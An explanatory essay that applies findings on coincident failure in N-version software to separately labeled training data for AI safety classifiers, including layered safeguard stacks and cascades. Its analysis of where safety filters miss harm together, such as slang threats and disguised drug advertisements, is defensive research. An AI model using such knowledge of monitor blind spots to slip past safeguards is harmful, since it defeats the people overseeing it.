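# Coincident Failure in N-Version Software and in Separately Labeled Safety Data

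## Multiple software versions, safety labels and the hope of separate errors

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable by writing it several times. Several teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, without talking to one another. All the versions run on every input, and a small program called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the one most versions gave. If one team has made a mistake, the other versions outvote it.

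Developers of AI safeguards train filters to catch harmful requests and replies, using examples that people have labeled as harmful or harmless. They have reason to try an approach similar to N-version software. A developer could hire two or three separate groups to label the data, in the hope that one group will get right what another gets wrong. How well this works depends on how often people who work separately still make mistakes on the same cases, a question software engineers have argued about since the 1980s.

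### Two programs and one failure in a million

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, trace the method to the computer scientists Chen and Avizienis, who took the idea from hardware. Engineers had long installed spare copies of components in case one broke, but copies do little for software. A program that has failed once on an input will in principle fail on it every time until somebody repairs the fault, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, and an identical copy will fail too. Chance comes in through the inputs, because nobody can predict which ones will occur in use; their probabilities are called the input profile. Since copies share their faults, protection has to come from different code, and the obvious way to get it is to ask different people to write it. Littlewood and colleagues credit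 Charles Babbage with probably the first proposal to use two computers, who were then people, on one calculation.

The arithmetic is short. Say that program A fails on one input in 1,000, and so does program B. If their failures are statistically independent, the chance that both fail on the same input is the product of the two rates:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Three such programs under a majority vote do nearly as well. The vote goes wrong when at least two of the three fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³ if each fails with probability p, or about three in a million here. This is attractive because testing alone can hardly establish a figure like that. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000 takes about 4,600 test inputs without a failure. The same confidence in a limit of one in a million would take about 4.6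 million.

The product rule is correct only if the two programs fail independently. In general, the pair's failure rate is A's failure rate multiplied by B's failure rate on the inputs where A fails. If B fails on one in ten of those inputs, the pair fails once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the product rule gives. B's overall failure rate can be the same as before, with more of its failures falling on inputs where A also fails.

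According to Littlewood and colleagues, early practitioners tended to use "independent" in two senses without distinguishing them. In the everyday sense, teams are independent if they do not communicate, while in the statistical sense, failures are independent if knowing that version A failed does not change the probability that version B fails. A manager can keep the teams apart, but somebody has to measure whether the finished programs fail independently. Avizienis called it a conjecture that separate work would give a "low probability" of similar errors. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that nobody could test this without a specific number. They had instead tested statistical independence on 27 programs and rejected it. The question has returned now that AI coding agents can produce dozens of versions. Ron and colleagues and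 *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) both report more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

### From harm policy to trained classifier

In labeling, an item is whatever the annotators judge, such as a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply, a post or an image. A harm policy is a set of written rules for what counts as harmful. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a full pipeline at the chip maker NVIDIA. The team's policy had 12 core categories of harm, such as violence, threats and illegal weapons, and they added nine finer ones after reading what annotators had written in. They collected prompts from existing datasets and used language models to generate replies. Twelve annotators labeled the conversations, with at least three assigned to each, and produced 86,736 labels. Auditors checked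 10 to 15% of every batch. The annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and a majority vote reduced their labels to one final label per conversation, safe or unsafe. When the result was unsafe, three language models voted on the reply alone, because a reply that refuses a harmful request is safe. The team then trained a classifier on these labels, a fairly small language model that reads a new prompt or reply and outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

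By that point the annotators are no longer involved. The classifier is the safeguard, mostly for items that nobody has labeled, and it may well have learned the annotators' systematic mistakes as correct.

Large developers combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists safety training of the model itself, classifiers that monitor its internal activity as it writes, scans that block some unsafe outputs in real time, and automated searches for bad patterns across conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) remark in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the reasoning behind such stacks, that one detector may catch what another misses, usually goes unstated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this reasoning as the old product rule: if the layers fail independently, the probability that all of them miss is the product of their miss rates.

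If several layers learn from the same labels, one team's misreading of the harm policy can affect all of them. Projects do reuse labels, and *GLiGuard* (2026) takes the labels for three of its four tasks unchanged from another project. A developer who pays for separate labeling teams, each with its own recruitment and management, hopes that the layers will learn from different judgments. Separate teams also make problems easier to find. When two teams label an item differently, either a team has made a mistake or the policy is unclear, so a reviewer can start with those items.

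A second labeling team adds work as well as wages, because its labels may have to be reconciled with the first team's. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), developers of driving systems described vendors who interpreted the labeling rules inconsistently and left them with fragmented datasets to harmonise. Those labels were for camera and sensor data, but I see no reason why harm labels would be easier to keep consistent.

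Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because keeping people apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

When annotators settle their disagreements together, it makes more sense to treat the whole team as the source of one version than to count each annotator separately. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts labeled 50 trial samples separately and then discussed the ambiguous cases until they agreed on all of them. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), eight annotators worked in two groups of four, then reviewed the disagreements together, refined the definitions and settled the labels by majority vote. These are sensible ways to get consistent labels, but they leave the group with one view of the hard items.

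### Where the two settings match and where they do not

| N-version programming | Safety labeling |
|---|---|
| Programming team | Labeling team |
| Version: one team's program | Version: one team's set of final labels |
| Input | Item |
| Specification | Harm policy |
| Correct output | Reference label, against which a team's label counts as right or wrong |
| Coincident failure: two or more programs fail on the same input | Coincident failure: two or more teams mislabel the same item |
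| Voter | Rule for combining the teams' labels |

Harm policies closely resemble software specifications. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) found that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were the major cause of common faults in the early experiments, and harm policies have many of both. For example, a ban on "offensive language", taken from *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026), does not settle whether a teacher may quote it.

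A program that computes whether three points fit inside a circle is right or wrong, but for some contested safety items no agreed fact settles the label. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why annotators disagree about harm: someone misunderstood or botched the task, the policy left room for interpretation, or the annotators hold different values. Only the first is much like a software bug, and a majority vote hides which of the three caused the disagreement.

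The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much the "correct" label can depend on the standard used. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", its classifiers have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Switching the largest model from loose to strict mode raised its F1 score, which errors in either direction reduce, from 76.0 to 91.4 out of 100 on the Aegis test prompts, but lowered it from 82.8 to 68.9 on ToxicChat. The most likely explanation is that the people who labeled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

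Reference labels usually come from another group of annotators. Agreement among them is useful but limited evidence that a label is correct. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose the same action, such as allowing or refusing, in 23,787 of 27,819 cases. The project still sent 932 of those cases to an adjudicator because a model's separate assessment differed.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the counterpart of a failing program is an annotator, a labeling team or a classifier. An annotator can err and be outvoted, leaving the team's label correct. A team can mislabel an item, and the classifier trained on its labels may still handle similar items correctly, or the classifier may fail where every label was right. The 74% agreement in *Aegis2.0* is between annotators on one team, but a developer who stacks classifiers needs to know how often the classifiers fail together.

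### Missed harm, false alarm and ways of combining channels

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful item through (a missed harm) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Both errors matter. OpenAI concedes that its stricter safeguards for GPT-5.6 can inconvenience benign users.

A second channel can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the developer combines it with the first. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can act alone, so the system misses a harmful item only if both channels miss it. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a plant protection system with two separate sets of sensors and computers, either of which can order a shutdown. A majority system needs two votes out of three. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only what it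 flags to a stronger second stage, which decides whether to block. A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, but false alarms are rare. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of use, whereas its predecessor had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, though the two differ in more than the cascade.

Take channels that each miss 10% of harmful items and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. With independent errors, the arrangements come out like this:

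| Arrangement | Missed harm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% |
| One-out-of-two (block if either flags) | 1% | 19% |
| Cascade (block only if both flag) | 19% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If the channels err on exactly the same items, every row shows 10% and 10%, and the extra channels add nothing. In the one-out-of-two system, coincident misses remove the benefit of the second channel, but coincident false alarms help slightly, since two channels that wrongly flag the same item block it only once. A developer who mainly fears missed harm should therefore worry most about harmful items that every channel mistakes for harmless ones.

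A second team has little to add on plain cases, which most teams will label correctly. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabeled prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, many of them borderline, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different safe-or-unsafe label from the original one. So the two sets of labels cannot share all their errors. They agree on the remaining 72.5%, but there both could be right or both could be wrong. Some items, like some inputs to a program, may be hard for almost anyone. Do separate teams make different mistakes on ambiguous harm cases, or mostly the same ones?

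## Experiments with independently written programs

Researchers studied independent failure in programmers' work long before anyone studied it in labelers' work. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, designed an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier researchers had either assumed that they do or noticed common faults without collecting the data for a statistical test.

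### Twenty-seven programs and one million test cases

Twenty-seven students took part, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification. The task, called the launch interceptor problem, came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results according to settings in the input.

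The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, but they could consult textbooks, as two separate companies might. They sent questions about the specification by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. They asked few questions, because Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities that another institute found when it used the problem in an earlier experiment.

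Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. A common set would have removed the same faults from every program, making shared faults look rarer than they are. The test was not very strict, since a program that fails on one case in 1,000 passes 200 random cases about 82% of the time.

Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the programs on one million random cases. For each case, a program produced the launch decision and 240 intermediate values. Knight and Leveson compared all of these with the output of a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already been tested on several million cases elsewhere. One wrong value or a crash counted as a failure. They estimated that a million such cases correspond to about twenty years of use, since a radar would detect an unusual event perhaps once every ten minutes.

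Taken one at a time, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, and the average was 702. But on 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same case | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### How many joint failures chance would produce

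Some joint failures would happen even if the programs failed independently. To find out how many, write p₁ for the failure rate of version 1 (its failures divided by one million), p₂ for that of version 2, and so on. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

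The remainder, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more programs fail. The published failure counts give P₀ = 0.981165 and P₁ = 0.018708, so P = 0.000127, or about 127 cases in a million. The observed number was almost ten times as high.

Knight and Leveson then asked whether luck could explain the excess. They calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the observed number of joint failures and n the number of test cases. The top of the fraction is the excess over what independence predicts. The bottom is the typical size of random variation, here about 11 cases. They reported z = 100.51, which corresponds to 126 expected cases instead of 127, a difference too small to matter. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, so with this many test cases about 153 joint failures would have done it.

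Chance explains the larger groups of coincident failures even less well. If the programs had failed independently, three or more would have failed together on about 0.5 cases per million, but they did so on 704.

The dependence also varied greatly between pairs of programs. The paper lists the joint failures for every pair made up of one Virginia program and one Irvine program. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, although version 20 failed on fewer than one case in 1,000 overall. The programmers who wrote these two versions worked on opposite sides of the United States, so a shared classroom cannot explain their joint failures. Versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 cases where version 7 failed. Version 24 failed on 260 cases, but never on the same case as a Virginia program.

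Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a later article by Knight and Leveson, gave an average failure rate of 0.00004 for three-version systems using majority voting, against 0.0007 for single versions. Allowing for rounding, that is an improvement of 15 to 20 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

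The average also includes some bad combinations. Version 10 never failed, but a three-version system that takes a vote among versions 3, 10 and 20 fails on 325 cases, because versions 3 and 20 both fail on those cases. A developer who had version 10 would have done better using it alone, but would have had no easy way of knowing that.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them occurred in more than one program. They describe two of these shared faults in detail.

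One mistake was made by four programmers, who compared the cosines of two angles where the launch conditions required comparing the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but they had to compare numbers with a supplied function that treats them as equal when they are close enough. Cosines change very slowly for small angles (the cosines of 1 degree and 2 degrees are 0.9998 and 0.9994), so two clearly different angles can have cosines that count as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

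The other concerns checking whether three points lie on a line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

The authors attributed the cosine fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis and the missing case to a lack of understanding of geometry. They did not think the specification had caused either mistake, or that ambiguity in it had caused any of the other common faults. They had suspected beforehand that people working separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

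Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later traced the failures of all 27 programs back to their faults. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already formalized this idea in a 1985 probability model. In other cases the programs failed together even though their errors were different. This puzzled Knight and Leveson for a while, since some of the faults were in completely unrelated parts of the programs. The explanation is that certain special inputs cause trouble at several points of the solution, so programmers who make errors at different points can still produce programs that fail on the same input.

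Programs can share a mistake without often failing together, as with the cosines, and they can also fail together because of different mistakes. I think this matters for labeling too, because two teams may give quite different reasons for their errors and still mislabel the same items. Finding that out requires comparing their labels item by item.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. They argued that the experiment had not tested the method as they practiced it, because the students had followed a "casual programming process" on a small problem, with too little testing and no proper rules for communication. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams had written an aircraft control program in six languages, and only one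 pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail together. They found no sign that anyone had tested whether the six UCLA programs failed independently. A NASA experiment did include such a test, on 20 programs that students at four universities wrote by a method close to UCLA's. Those programs also did not fail independently, and Kelly was on the team. I find this the most persuasive part of the reply, because it answers the critics' complaint about method with data that one of them helped produce.

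On quality, they pointed out that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates existed. The 200 test cases were only an entry requirement, and the students had done their own testing beforehand. On problem size, the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but the UCLA one prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programs less room to differ.

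Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure has more merit. They counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions failed, even if the two wrong outputs were different. But a voter that receives three different outputs can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it gives no result when one is needed. That is right for a program that has to keep an aircraft flying. It is less convincing where a safe fallback exists, as in the Swedish railway system they describe, which turns the signals red when its two programs disagree. The issue hardly comes up with safe-or-unsafe labels, since two teams that both get an item wrong must have given it the same label.

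The use of students remains a weakness, though UCLA also used them. Knight and Leveson mention a single case in which the faults of an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. They also suggest that students might make more random errors than professionals, which would mean that professionals fail together more often, but neither side had data on this.

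### Better evidence for the method

Stronger support for N-version programming came from a 2002 experiment in Hong Kong, described by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Thirty-four teams of four undergraduates each wrote the NASA experiment's program, which estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. On 100,000 random cases, 30 of the 34 versions never failed. The other four produced 57 joint failures, each involving two versions.

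The calculation from the 1986 experiment, applied to these four failure counts, gives about 63 expected joint failures, so the 57 observed show no overall excess. Individual pairs do differ from what independence predicts. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with about 8 expected, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with 17 expected. Version 34 was involved in all 57 joint failures. It was a poor program whose programmers had hard-coded results for particular test inputs.

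Cai and colleagues credit a more mature specification, better training and cleaner procedures. I suspect that the acceptance test was a large part of the reason. The teams had to pass about 1,200 test cases before their programs counted as finished, and Cai and colleagues describe one set of cases for all of them, a filter that the 1986 experiment deliberately avoided. Earlier in development, the teams had made many mistakes in common. Thirteen of them got the same setting wrong in the display module, one of the easiest parts of the program. Four forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, a mistake that eleven of the NASA teams had also made 17 years before.

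If this is right, separate teams do make the same mistakes, but a good common test can remove many of them. For labeling, the equivalent would be a set of practice items with known answers that every team must do well on before it starts. Such a test only helps with mistakes its designers thought of. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in 20 programs, with fewer than 12% of the faults positively correlated. Most of the seven shared faults were trivial and would be easy to find with ordinary testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

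Cai and colleagues' estimate from the Hong Kong experiment, that three versions together are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, is too high. They divide the 57 joint failures by the number of possible three-version systems, but this counts each failing pair only once when it belongs to 32 of those systems. Under a majority vote, the average three-version system fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 cases, against 139 for a single version, which is still an improvement of about 460 times.

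### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification word for word, with 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers. Five agent systems with a total of 23 models, each used with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), gave 69 configurations. The researchers asked each configuration to write one program. Forty-eight of the configurations wrote programs that passed 200 random test cases. Of the other 21, twelve delivered no usable program, five wrote programs that crashed and four wrote programs that gave wrong answers.

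On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The researchers counted 429 joint failures where independence predicts 115, which gives z = 29.20. The agents did not fail more independently than the students, even though their joint failures exceeded the prediction by a factor of 3.7, compared with almost ten for the students. The count treats a case on which two programs fail the same as a case on which eighteen do. The published numbers fit a simple explanation, that 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. The Python programs alone had 419 joint failures, as did the Rust programs and the Pascal programs, and no three-version system failed on more than 419 cases.

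The most common fault affected two launch conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right approach is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. For example, the smallest circle that contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they do not.

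Programs in different languages or from different vendors still failed together. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems. Ron and colleagues note that the models behind the agents have overlapping training data.

The researchers trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. The circumcircle error is conceptual. It is clear enough what it means for three points to fit inside a circle, but the programs got the geometry wrong. Ambiguous wording accounts for a smaller group of failures, in two conditions about angles. The specification does not say whether to measure the angle between two lines from the inside or the outside. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they give different answers in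 borderline cases when a program uses the function that treats close numbers as equal. *Shape of Code's reliability via n version programming (2026)*, a blog post about the two experiments, also lists the fuzziness of computer arithmetic among the practical problems.

This resembles the cosine fault of 1986, in which a method that is correct in exact arithmetic also failed under limited precision. The earlier researchers attributed that fault to the programmers' lack of knowledge. Whether to blame a shared error on the people or on their instructions is evidently a matter of judgment. Anyone who examines shared labeling errors will face the same choice, and it affects the remedy, since one would retrain the annotators if they were at fault and rewrite the harm policy if it was.

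Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible three-version systems. The mean number of failures was 387 for single programs and 131 for three-version systems using a majority vote. About 68% of the three-version systems had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

One program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the mean for single programs would be 173 failures, and the mean for three-version systems would hardly change. A majority vote works well against one bad program, but it cannot correct the circle error when two of the three programs share it.

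### Two studies of model-written programs

Two studies from July 2026 covered more tasks, but simpler ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 programming-contest problems, with programs by twelve models in five languages. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to tell the models apart, and they did not include the largest models. They counted a program or voting system as correct on a problem only if it passed every test.

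By this measure, a single program was correct 88% of the time, a majority of three 90% and a majority of five 91%. The gain was a little over 40% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all three programs, the share was only 27%. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

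No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, but one of the two reached 98% by itself. Voting can do better than the average member and still do worse than the best one, as with version 10 in the 1986 experiment.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same error. They used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. As with the cosines, the same mistake made different programs fail on different inputs.

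In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied one-out-of-two systems, which fail only if both programs fail. For three contest problems, they collected thousands of programs that people had submitted before language models were in common use, and had 14 models write thousands more. For each kind of pair, they divided the average failure rate of single programs by the average failure rate of pairs. The table shows two of their results, along with the factor expected if the programs failed independently.

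| Problem and average failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (length of a number sequence), 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors (is n! divisible by m?), 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human and one model program usually did best. In some comparisons, the two programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Human and model programs tended to fail on different inputs. On the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 test cases, while about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. This is encouraging for combining human and machine labels, although these were arithmetic problems with undisputed answers.

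The large improvement factors owe much to the chance of drawing a perfect program. To study very reliable programs, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst ones step by step until most of those left were perfect. Suppose that one program in 100 is faulty, and that all the faulty ones fail on the same five of 5,000 test cases. Two programs drawn at random are both faulty only once in 10,000 draws, so the improvement factor is 100, even though the faulty programs always fail together. A developer who already has two particular programs therefore cannot count on such a factor.

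The two studies also disagree on how much mixing programming languages helps. Almeida and colleagues found large gains from pairing programs written in different languages, such as C++ and Java, but mixing languages brought only a small gain in the study of 224 problems. The studies used different problems and measures, so it is hard to say which result would carry over to other software.

### How much voting gained in different tasks

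The three-version experiments are directly comparable. The figures for the NASA experiment and for an early UCLA experiment by Kelly and Avizienis come from the reply to the critics from around 1990, and the three-version rate for Hong Kong is the corrected one.

| Experiment | Programs | Single failure rate | Three-version failure rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 15 to 20 times |
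| NASA, four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Kelly and Avizienis | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 0.0014 | 0.000003 | 460 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.0004 | 0.00013 | 3 times |

Voting beat the average single program in every experiment, by a factor of between 1.4 and 460. Even on the same task, the factor was 15 to 20 with programs written by students and three with programs written by coding agents. I would not use any of these factors to predict the improvement on another task, let alone in labeling.

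A million test cases may expose only a handful of different mistakes. The tests measure precisely how often these particular programs fail together, but the result depends on how many programmers happened to make each mistake. If nine of the coding agents' programs, instead of eighteen, had shared the 419 failures, the mean for three-version systems would have been about 36 instead of 131. Knight and Leveson were careful to limit their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

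Kelly's row may be the most relevant to labeling. His programs failed on 27% of the test cases, which Knight and Leveson thought he might have chosen for their difficulty. If three programs each fail 27% of the time independently, their majority is still wrong on about 18% of the cases. The observed figure was 20%. Mistakes may well be this common on ambiguous harm items, and a majority of three would then help little even if the teams' errors were independent.

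## The Eckhardt–Lee model and varying difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a general explanation for joint failures like those in the 1986 experiment. They showed that whenever some inputs are harder than others, even teams with no contact will, on average, write programs that fail together more often than the product rule predicts.

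### A random input and a random program

The model has two sources of randomness. The first is the input X, a random variable that takes each value x with probability Q(x), where Q is the input profile.

The other, more unusually, is the program. Nobody can tell in advance exactly which program a team will write, so Eckhardt and Lee treat the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to the specification. Some of these are correct and many contain faults. Let S(π) be the probability that a team writes program π. It depends on the specification and on the programmers' training and methods. Nobody could list all these probabilities, but the argument requires only that they exist.

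For every program and input, let v(π, x) be 1 if program π fails on x and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the programs gives the difficulty function:

θ(x) = Σ v(π, x) S(π), summed over all programs π

θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. If 1,000 teams each wrote a program and 300 of the programs failed on some input, θ for that input would be about 0.3. An input that most programmers get wrong is difficult in this sense, with a high θ, even if they all consider it trivial. Littlewood and colleagues point out that changing how people develop the programs can also change θ.

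The failure rate of a random program on a random input is the average of θ over the input profile:

P(one fails) = Σ θ(x) Q(x) = E[θ]

### From difficulty to joint failure

Now let two teams work separately, which in the model means two independent draws from the same population. Take a particular input x. The first program fails on it with probability θ(x), and so does the second. Since neither draw affects the other,

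P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The product rule is therefore correct for any single input. This property is called conditional independence. Once the input is known, learning that the first program failed does not change the probability that the second will fail. Littlewood and colleagues remark that even supporters of N-version programming might regard this as an unattainable ideal.

In use, however, the input varies, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over the input profile:

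P(both fail) = Σ θ(x)² Q(x) = E[θ²]

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the main result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what the product rule gives. The second is the part it leaves out, and a variance is never negative. Dividing by E[θ], the probability that the first program fails, gives

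P(second fails given first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

If the failures were independent, this would be just E[θ].

### Why teams that never communicate fail together

Hard inputs cause a disproportionate share of failures, so an input on which one program has failed is probably harder than average, and it is equally hard for the other program.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the product rule's 0.25. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

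A failure is also evidence that the program may be a bad one. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* describes a "precise duality" between the choice of input and the choice of program. Because some programs are worse than others, a single program fails on two random inputs more often than the product rule predicts. But when two programs are drawn separately, the quality of one is not evidence about the quality of the other. Differences in quality between teams therefore do not make the teams fail together, but differences in difficulty between inputs do.

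The failures are independent only if Var(θ) is zero, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that this requires θ to be the same for every input that ever occurs. As many programs would have to fail on the most routine input as on the most difficult one. They thought this unlikely in most applications and noted that anyone who multiplies failure rates is implicitly assuming it.

Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, but two programs from this population fail together on about six inputs in a million, roughly 145 times as often as the product rule predicts. They calculated that a majority-vote system would need 17 versions from this population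 to get below one failure in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. If every input instead caused 30% of the programs to fail, the programs would be very unreliable but would fail independently.

### Five inputs and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. The first column shows how likely a team is to write each program.

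| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the input | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | | fails | | fails | |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | | | fails | fails | |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | | | fails | fails | |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | | | | | fails |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs 2 and 3 fail on x₃, for example, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Weighting the difficulties by the probabilities of the inputs gives a failure rate of 0.0058 for one program. Weighting their squares gives a probability of 0.0037 that two programs fail together. The product rule would give 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is 110 times too low. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

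### The same calculation for labels

Littlewood and colleagues note that this kind of model can also describe mistakes shared by different people doing the same task. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied the same reasoning to breast cancer screening, where a specialist examines X-ray images helped by a program that highlights suspicious features. They count a wrong decision as a failure even if it was the best anyone could have made, for instance because the image was misleading. In safety labeling, too, some wrong labels are the best anyone could have given.

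The numbers in the following labeling example are invented. Failure means missed harm, so only harmful items count. Suppose that they come in three kinds:

- Clear items, such as a plain request for help in building a bomb, make up 90%. A randomly drawn team misses one with probability 0.01.
- Hard items, such as a threat in unfamiliar slang, make up 6%, and θ is 0.3.
- Misleading items, such as a drug advertisement that reads like one for party supplies, make up 4%. More than half of competent judges get these wrong, and θ is 0.6.

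Out of 10,000 harmful items, the expected numbers of misses are:

| Kind of item | Items | Missed by one team | Missed by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 90 | 1 |
| Hard | 600 | 180 | 54 |
| Misleading | 400 | 240 | 144 |
| All | 10,000 | 510 | 199 |

A single team misses 5.1% of harmful items, and both teams miss 1.99%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.051² = 0.26%, or 26 items in 10,000 instead of 199. In a one-out-of-two system, adding the second team therefore reduces missed harm by a factor of 2.6, compared with almost 20 under the product rule.

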